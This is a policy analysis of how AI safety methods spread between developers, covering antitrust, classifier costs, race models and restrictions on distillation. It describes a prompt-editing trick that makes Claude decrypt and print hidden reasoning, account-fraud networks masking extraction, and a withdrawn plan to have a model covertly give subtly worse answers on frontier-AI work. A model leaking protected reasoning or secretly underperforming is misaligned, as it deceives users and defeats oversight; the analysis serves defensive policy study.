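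Some researchers who leave don't join a rival. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research and first author of its 2025 classifier paper, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. There seems to be no published count of safety researchers who move between developers, so how much they spread techniques this way is a guess. Their moves probably help companies in San Francisco, whose employees know one another, more than those in Paris or Hangzhou.

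### What the law allows rivals to share

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint promise to slow development could look like an agreement to restrict output. Another law, which encourages joint research, protects companies only partially.

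Sharing a way to catch jailbreaks is much less risky. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies said that exchanging technical information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Companies get into trouble when they exchange information about prices, output or plans. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

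AI companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow one, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said they didn't need one, and that OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks by mid-September 2026. It also quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects AI companies of wanting barriers against new competitors.

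Two senators have proposed a limited antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether companies that agree to slow a release need special protection. Antitrust law therefore seems a poor reason to withhold a safety technique, but a fairly good reason to refuse to agree on a pause.

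### What a safeguard costs to run

A follower that has the method still has to pay to run it. Anthropic's figures for its classifiers are the clearest guide to the cost. If a company spent $500 million a year running its models and received 100 million requests a day, the 2025 system, which added about 23 percent to computing, would cost it $115 million a year and turn away an extra 380,000 requests a day, most of them presumably harmless. The 2026 system, which adds about 1 percent, would cost $5 million a year and turn away an extra 50,000 requests a day.

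The computing needed for the safeguard fell unevenly. Anthropic first built a stronger classifier that read each question and answer together, then cut the computing it needed by a factor of about 40, mainly by having a probe check everything first. A follower that copied the 2025 design would be using a safeguard that Anthropic had already found too demanding to run and too easy to get around.

Even a small drawback to a safeguard can matter to a company that is losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which the unsafe choice offered more speed. Those who had fallen behind chose it more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. The result suggests that followers, who are behind by definition, would be the most tempted to skip a safeguard, though volunteers in an experiment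 may not behave like executives with shareholders.

Cheaper computing wouldn't necessarily help followers resist the pressure to skip safety techniques. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a theoretical study of competing developers, finds that the effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with added computing power. If performance improves faster, a follower that gets a discount on chips may spend the savings on catching up.

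Leaders skip safeguards too. According to CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, OpenAI released a model in April 2025 after some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off", and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI could have delayed the release when the testers raised the concern.

### Customers, courts and legislators

Business customers pay for some kinds of safety. A bank wants a chatbot that doesn't insult people or leak their account details, and will choose its supplier accordingly. It has much less reason to care whether the model might help a stranger build a weapon, because the bank would bear only a tiny share of that harm. This could help explain the uneven results for GLM-5.2, which resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried but never refused to build an exploit. A company that lets an agent read its email needs protection from hijacking,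 but refusing to write exploits mostly protects other people.

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to others. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI announced parental controls within about a week. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced the decision, although OpenAI may already have been working on the controls. Liability is a weaker threat when the harm would be enormous, as when a model contributes to a pandemic, because a small developer can't lose more than it owns.

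Laws can require safeguards before anyone is hurt. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But these laws mostly require plans, tests and reports, so a developer could comply without using anything as strong as Anthropic's classifiers, unless it had promised such safeguards in its own framework.

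China regulates some model behaviour more directly. Under a 2024 technical standard, a public chatbot should refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted ones. Much of the forbidden material is political, so the standard may do little to stop models from helping with weapons. But it gives developers targets for both answering forbidden questions and refusing permitted ones, which American law does not.

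The American rules may also change. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a leaked draft of a federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. By his reading, the bill would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests or report incidents, and would undo most of the main laws in California, Illinois and New York. If he is right, a company that leads in safety techniques has also been lobbying to remove some of the pressure on others to adopt them.

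### A race in which both sides get the safety insight

More sharing can backfire if a safer technology tempts people to take more risks with it, though so far sharing has looked good for everyone except perhaps the company that shares. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this problem with two rival states and notes that technology companies face similar pressures.

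Each player has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. In every round, both players choose at the same time whether to deploy the technology and how capable a version to use, up to their own level of knowledge. A player below level 3 that deploys the most capable version it can causes a disaster with probability δ₀. Deploying a version one level lower carries a smaller risk, δ₁, but is less likely to win. Deploying a version with capability C has no effect with probability σ_C, and otherwise ends in victory or disaster.

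The player with the more capable version gets the first attempt. If the two versions are equally capable, chance decides who goes first. If nobody wins or causes a disaster, each player below level 3 moves up a level with probability α. A player at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is between 0 and 1 and measures how much each player minds losing to the other. Stafford and colleagues call e *enmity*. If there is a disaster, both players get −1, so it is always worse than losing.

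A safety insight that both players receive lowers δ₀, so the total risk falls if they carry on as before. But they may instead respond with what economists call *risk compensation*: a player that had been holding back may now decide its most capable version is safe enough to use, and its rival may then hurry to deploy first.

One of the draft's examples sets δ₁ = 0.05, σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.05, α = 0.25 and e = 0.3, with the leader at level 2 and the follower at level 1. When δ₀ is below about 17 percent, both players always deploy the most capable version they have. Between about 17 and 20 percent, only the follower waits. Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the follower catches up, both use the safer version.

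Suppose δ₀ is 16 percent. Let T be the chance of an eventual disaster once the players are level and P the chance from the starting position. Then

T = δ₀(1 + σ₂) / [1 − σ₂²(1 − α)²] ≈ 0.168

P = δ₀(1 + σ₂) + σ₁σ₂(1 − α)[αT + (1 − α)P] ≈ 0.171

The first part of P is the chance that the leader's attempt causes a disaster in the current round, or that the follower's does if the leader's produces no result. The rest covers rounds in which neither attempt produces a result and the leader doesn't reach level 3.

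At 22 percent, with the same enmity, both players wait. The only danger comes if the follower catches up before the leader masters the technology. Even then both use the safer version, so T is δ₁(1 + σ₁) / [1 − σ₁²(1 − α)²], or about 0.087, and

P = α(1 − α)T / [1 − (1 − α)²] ≈ 0.037

The table shows the percentage chance of disaster, calculated from the model for two levels of enmity. Where more than one outcome is stable, it uses the safest.

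| Risk of the most capable version (δ₀) | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3.7 | 23.5 |
| 16 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

An insight that cuts δ₀ from 22 to 16 percent makes a disaster more than four times as likely between moderate rivals. The same insight reduces the danger between bitter rivals, because they were already deploying their most capable versions. Sharing therefore lowers total risk when the players are already taking the risk that the insight reduces. If they have been holding back, a modest improvement can do harm. In this example, even a cut to 8 percent leaves the moderate rivals worse off than before.

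These sudden jumps occur partly because the model has only a few levels of knowledge and capability. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model of competing companies, developed with Trager, and calls an overall increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. In that model, competition usually cancels part of the benefit of a safety breakthrough, and sometimes all of it. The benefit is most secure when companies already operate at a *performance boundary*, where making the system more capable would cost too much, so they can't trade the added safety for more performance.

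The models probably apply better to some techniques than to others. A classifier that makes it acceptable to release a dangerous model could lead to more releases, and Anthropic might not have sold Fable 5 to ordinary subscribers without one. A better test for dangerous capabilities is less likely to increase releases, since it may just as well show that a model is too dangerous to release.

A leader could also attach conditions to sharing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, describes a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers countries help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons. The shared knowledge keeps the follower able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the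 deal. It wouldn't have that reason if it had simply paid the follower to stop. When winning is worth a great deal, though, the deal works only if the follower is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind.

### Whether knowledge or willingness is scarcer

If few developers use a technique that is public and affordable, it is more likely that the others don't want to use it than that they don't know how. Lack of knowledge is the more likely reason when leaders describe the technique vaguely or outsiders' versions of it fail.

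| Technique | Tighter limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Willingness, except for small models | Outsiders have rebuilt several published methods, with weaker results on small models |
| A basic filter on a hosted model | Willingness | Good classifiers are free to download |
| A filter that resists determined attackers | Knowledge | Anthropic needed thousands of hours of attacks and kept its data private |
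| Filtering of training data | Knowledge | Six of ten open-weight reports mention it, some in only a few sentences |
| Weights that resist tampering | Knowledge, for leaders too | Published defences fail when other researchers attack them |
| Monitoring of accounts | Knowledge | Outsiders can't observe it, and the Forum shares only with members |
| Safety frameworks | Willingness | The texts are public, but eight of the twenty companies that promised one had not published a full version |
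| Testing a model after hostile retraining | Willingness | OpenAI published its method, and no other leading open-weight developer had reported such a test |

The verdict on refusal training is the least certain. Budathoki and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a developer may release a less safe model without realising it. Running a public safety test before and after training would reveal much of the damage. If a developer doesn't run one, outsiders can't tell whether it had never heard of the problem or had read the research and chose not to test.

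## How restrictions on copying change the speed at which safety methods spread

Leading developers and the American government are trying to make closed models harder to copy, mainly to stop rivals from acquiring capabilities. But a follower that loses access to Claude can no longer see how Claude handles a request for help with a weapon, and some of the restrictions also hinder outside researchers. The restrictions may therefore delay safety methods as well as capabilities, and it matters which they delay more.

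### Contracts, borders and accounts

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. AI companies tolerate distillation for training smaller, less advanced systems, but copying a leading model without permission breaks their terms of use, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. These terms cover safety behavior as well as capabilities, so a rival that trained its model on Claude's refusals to make it more cautious would break the same rule as one that copied Claude's programming skills.

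A contract is hard to enforce against a company on another continent. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, from early 2026, considers using trade-secret and computer-fraud laws instead. It notes that whether a model's outputs are trade secrets is an open legal question, and that prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China.

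Anthropic also refuses to sell access to Claude in China. The ban covers everyone there, including university researchers who only want to test Claude's refusals. Companies can get around it through resellers. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that the resellers' networks control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, opened with false identities and stolen payment methods. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones to hide the pattern. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

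Anthropic has since become faster at finding these accounts. By October 2026 it said it had banned tens of thousands, sometimes in under two hours. It sets tighter usage limits for customers who keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September it has also charged for blocked requests in areas where it believes fewer than 0.1 percent of blocks are mistakes, so a failed attempt now costs the attacker money.

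### Hidden reasoning and preserved thinking

CNN Chile reports that distillers want Claude's reasoning traces more than anything else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) from AWS, the Amazon cloud business that resells Claude. Customers who want to read the full text have to ask their account team (AWS, *Extended thinking*).

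The customer's software stores the encrypted reasoning in what Anthropic calls a thinking block and sends it back with each new message so that Claude can continue its earlier reasoning. The customer can't read the block, but Claude can, so distillers try to trick Claude into revealing its contents. Some ask it to repeat its reasoning character by character. One developer tested 12,000 requests, each with a different trick.

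A better trick is to edit earlier parts of the conversation. Suppose a customer asks Claude to find a flaw in a program and receives an answer with a thinking block. The customer then rewrites the original instructions so that they seem to ask Claude to copy out its notes, and sends everything back. Claude may decrypt the block and print its contents.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a defence against this. The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. Developers can instead have the API drop the block, and Claude then answers without seeing its earlier reasoning.

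The check covers some accounts and not others, depending on the model.

| Model | Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Covered | Not covered |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. That presumably makes older accounts more valuable to resellers, at least for the models in the second row.

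Another check ties reasoning to the account that created it. On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the API drops any thinking block that comes from an unlinked account. This makes it harder for distillers to continue saved conversations after a ban. Anthropic also restricts moving a session from an advanced model to a weaker one, whose safeguards might be easier to bypass.

The restrictions also burden honest customers. Many programs edit old messages for ordinary reasons, such as summarising a long conversation to save space, and developers have had to rewrite some of these programs. Dropping the blocks avoids the errors but can make Claude produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

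### How much less rivals extract

Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that "early evidence" showed distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 percent less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the same claim as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted than before. Anthropic said the amount was too small to measure on some days.

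Anthropic measured this itself, and it can only count extraction that it recognises. If a rival found a method that looked like ordinary use, Anthropic's figure would fall even though the copying continued. The company says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences, and it expects distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely. Distillers also spread their traffic across Anthropic's API, other companies' clouds and other developers' models, so some may have moved elsewhere.

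Even if Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99 percent cut is accurate, the difference between the two figures is large. Anthropic says DeepSeek collected more than 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July. A 90 percent cut would leave about 1.2 million, eight times the 150,000 that Lambert, writing in Interconnects, judged would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. A 99 percent cut would leave about 121,000, which is below Lambert's figure. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's claim concerns reasoning tokens, and exchanges vary greatly in length.

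### What the American government has done

The White House addressed the issue in a memorandum on 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum committed the administration to sharing information about distillation with American developers, helping them coordinate their defences, working with them on best practices, and exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

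Kratsios also wrote that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they make, according to Eadicicco's *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies" and that China's progress came from its own effort and international cooperation. Distillation can also weaken safeguards unintentionally; in experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, student models lost some of their refusals after training on entirely harmless material.

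The September advisory, in which the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named four Chinese developers, was only a warning. H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, is mainly intended to introduce penalties. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. Huizenga also offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would attach the bill to a larger one. Congress had apparently not passed it by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged the government to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

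The bill as introduced would require the State Department to identify and publicly name foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks". The Commerce Department and other agencies would then vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to them. The president could also freeze their American assets.

The bill defines an attack as extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials can infer the purpose from signs such as the volume of requests, coordination between accounts, and timing that matches another model's development.

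Past Entity List cases suggest that a listing alone wouldn't stop a determined developer. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and the company still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. Just Security notes that other Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of a listing and carried on.

In October two other representatives proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for stopping them.

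On 20 November, the chairmen of the House Select Committee on China and the House Committee on Homeland Security released the House report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), after a seven-month investigation. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, but its main concern is American dependence on Chinese models. Its twelve recommendations include bans on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

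Bans on use could slow the spread of safeguards, which the chairmen probably didn't intend. Government agencies and power companies care a great deal about hijacked agents and leaked data, so a developer that can't sell to them has less reason to copy the safeguards they would ask for. The effect may be small, because Chinese developers may have few such paying customers now.

### Calculating the safeguard lag

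Supporters of these measures argue that delaying rivals improves safety. George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, said that every month of delay is a month to build safeguards. Whether that is true of a follower's model depends on two delays.

Let C be the number of months by which the follower trails the leader in a dangerous capability, and S the number of months by which it trails in safeguards that match. The follower's safeguard lag is then

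L = S − C

This assumes that the leader had safeguards ready when it reached the capability. If the leader needed another g months to build them, the follower's lag is S + g − C. A restriction that delays the follower's capabilities by a further ΔC and its safeguards by a further ΔS changes the lag by ΔS − ΔC, so it shortens the lag only if it delays capabilities more than safeguards.

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

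| Situation | C | S | Safeguard lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Restriction delays only the capability | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Restriction delays both equally | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Restriction delays safeguards more | 9 | 16 | 7 |

The follower's lag drops to one month when the follower can keep working on its safeguards without the leader's model. It can do this for most of the techniques in the earlier sections. A follower doesn't need a Claude account to read Anthropic's paper on constitutional classifiers, download Qwen3Guard, write a safety framework or use ThinkSafe on its own model. It can have a filter ready and tested before its model becomes dangerous.

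Some safeguards can't be finished until the model exists. For example, a developer has to retrain an activation probe for each new model, and tests that draw out a model's full ability to help with weapons need the finished model. A restriction on copying delays these safeguards as much as it delays the capability, so it postpones the danger without shortening the lag between the capability and its safeguards.

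The lag grows to seven months for methods that depend on the leader's outputs. A developer might want to train its model on Claude's refusals, study how Claude reasons about a borderline request, or infer Claude's principles from its choices. It might also use a leader's model as a tool, as Astroware did when it translated HaloGuard's training prompts. A follower without access would have to use a weaker model or people for this work.

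If the accusations against the Chinese developers are accurate, the restrictions probably deprive them of little safety material, since they don't seem to have been trying to copy Claude's refusals. The direct effect on them should be closer to the second row of the table than to the last.

Indirect effects could still raise S. In the race experiment described earlier, people who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and a restriction is meant to make followers fall behind. A company short of computing power might cut safety testing before it cuts training. Leaders might also publish less about their safeguards for fear of helping rivals, which would raise S even for followers that had never used distillation.

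The lag also does not show when the unprotected period begins. Without the restriction, the follower's model is unprotected from month 4 to month 10. In the last row of the table, it is unprotected from month 9 to month 16, which is one month longer but gives hospitals and software companies five more months to fix their systems beforehand. If the follower never adds safeguards, S is undefined and the restriction can only postpone the danger.

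### Measured gaps and delayed releases

Several groups have estimated C, but they compared different sets of models. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind the best closed ones, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 (both cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*). Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 at about seven months.

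The gap may be shorter for dangerous skills. The House report says an American developer found GLM-5.3 about as good at building complete exploits as Mythos Preview, a model that developers had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. On this evidence, the example's value of 4 for C is low but not absurd.

None of these estimates can show whether the new defences have widened the gap. Tom's Hardware projects that the gap could reach nine months if the curbs on distillation slow Chinese developers further. Newer American models would also widen it, even without these defences. The same article gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. A recent change to the index's method had slightly lowered the Chinese scores.

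More direct evidence comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by The Business Times on 26 November. It reports that American developers had tightened their defences against distillation over the preceding months, and that on 19 November a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

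Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One unnamed person told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. The same person said the new chip rule could delay the release further, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot's case concerns only chips. The company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all its overseas computing power. It made this forecast when the rule was a week old. DeepSeek is also struggling with hidden reasoning traces, according to a report by The Information that Tom's Hardware mentions.

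One anonymous source is weak evidence for a causal claim, and a company that is behind schedule has reasons to blame its rivals. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is true, the company may have partly made up for the delay to its flagship.

The two restrictions may also reinforce each other. A follower needs chips to train on the answers it collects, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, recommends that the White House address this connection. But the restrictions could affect safety differently. A company without access to Claude's reasoning can still train a classifier on its own data, while losing chips makes all training harder, including safety training. A small classifier such as HaloGuard needs few chips, however.

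None of these estimates or reports measures S. The closest substitute is the earlier list of reproductions, in which outsiders published their own versions of four techniques 12 to 28 months after the leaders did. Those dates show when someone wrote about a method, and many of the writers were academics or small companies with no dangerous model to protect.

A government tester could measure S fairly easily for one safeguard at a time. It would choose a fixed set of harmful requests and jailbreaks and record the date when a leader's model first refused, say, 90 percent of them with its outside filters switched off. It would then run the same test on every later model. S would be the number of months from that date until a follower's model reached the same score. The tester would need to keep the requests secret so that developers couldn't train on them, and would need the leader's permission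 to switch off the filters.

For GLM-5.3's hacking skills, the lag may still be growing. Z.ai released the model in August with skills close to those of a restricted American model, and Anthropic's investigation concluded that users could easily get around GLM-5.3's safeguards. But Anthropic has a stake in that finding, and Z.ai spent two weeks strengthening its controls before it released the weights.

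### What outside researchers lose

Researchers outside the leading companies study reasoning traces to find out whether they give warning of bad behaviour. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they could read what the model had written before it cheated on a task. With later models, most researchers read a summary written by another model, which might leave out the relevant sentence. The instructions given to the summarising model may also change, according to AWS's documentation. If Claude seems to mention its doubts less often than it did in spring, a researcher can't be sure whether Claude has changed or only the summaries have.

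Preserved thinking rules out another kind of experiment. A researcher might give Claude a problem and a hint about the answer, let it reason, then delete the hint but keep the reasoning to see whether Claude still reaches the same answer. On the covered models and accounts, the API would now reject that request or drop the reasoning. Tying reasoning to an account also makes it harder to check other people's work. If a second team tried to continue the first team's saved conversation from an unlinked account, Claude would answer without its earlier reasoning and might well behave differently.

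Anyone whose work resembles an attack risks account bans and automatic blocking. A safety test can involve thousands of similar requests, many of them about weapons or the model's reasoning. Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1 percent for its distillation filter, but the rate for a small group can be much higher than the average. Suppose a service receives 100 million legitimate requests a day, 10,000 of them from safety researchers. If a filter blocked all of the researchers' requests and no other legitimate ones, its false positive rate would be 0.01 percent.

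Anthropic's most contentious restriction was brief. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said in the system card that it would limit Claude's usefulness for work on frontier language models, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic argued that recent models could speed up their own development. It also said that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and that enforcing this rule through safeguards would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

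These limits would have been invisible, unlike Fable's switch to another model on biology questions. Anthropic planned to alter the user's prompt, adjust Claude's internal activations or slightly retrain it, so that Fable would keep answering but less effectively. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

Safety researchers also train models, so some could have been among those organisations. A researcher who gets a refusal can switch to another tool, but one who gets subtly worse code might see the experiment fail and publish the conclusion that a promising defence doesn't work. Most safety projects are much smaller than the systems Anthropic had in mind, so few would probably have triggered the limits, but no researcher could have checked whether theirs had. Anthropic withdrew the policy that month after what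 Willison describes as widespread outrage from the research community.

### Exemptions for research

H.R. 8283 would add a legal risk for some researchers. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that it relies too much on terms of service, which differ between companies, change often and forbid much harmless conduct. She would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also asks for clauses, known as safe harbours, that would protect people doing open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing from penalties if they stay within set limits.

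The text of the bill as introduced supports her concern. Suppose a British university trains a small model on Claude's answers, without Anthropic's permission, to test whether refusals survive distillation. The bill could cover this experiment because the university is a foreign organisation and Anthropic's terms may forbid using a closed model's outputs this way. The bill exempts training that the model's owner allows, but it has no exemption for research. An American university would not face the penalties, which apply only to foreigners. The State Department would be unlikely to list a British university beside DeepSeek, but the university's lawyers might still advise against the experiment.

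Exempting safety discussions from export restrictions could keep safety methods spreading between countries. A proposal published in Just Security would have the Commerce Department put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List but exempt discussions of AI safety and risk. These companies would get published papers with or without the exemption. It would matter for unpublished advice, such as an American engineer explaining to Moonshot why a classifier keeps missing a certain jailbreak.

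A legal exemption doesn't oblige a company to provide access, so researchers still depend on developers to grant it. Developers already make exceptions when it suits them. For example, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in August 2025, it still allowed OpenAI access for safety testing.

Unlike most researchers, OpenAI had a model that Anthropic wanted to test in return, and staff who could call someone at Anthropic. A doctoral student whose account Anthropic closes by mistake has neither. Researchers who ask the account team for full reasoning traces face the same problem, since the developer decides who may examine its model and could turn away its critics. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a promise not to withdraw access over unfavourable results would help.

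Such a scheme need not help rivals much. If Lambert is right that 150,000 exchanges would barely improve a rival's model, 5,000 full traces, a thirtieth as many, would improve it even less. A project that received 5,000 would still have enough to study how often Claude mentions a hint or a doubt. Anthropic would have to stop people from pooling their allowances, and it might exclude subjects such as hacking, where even a few hundred good traces could be worth stealing.

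Leading developers could also publish the safety material that the restrictions now keep from other developers. For example, Anthropic could release a set of Claude's refusals with the full reasoning behind them, along with harmless questions that Claude answered. Other developers could then study or copy Claude's caution without an account, and the material would do little to make their models more capable. But it would also show attackers how Claude decides what to refuse, so Anthropic would have to leave out the cases where that knowledge would help someone get around Claude's refusals.
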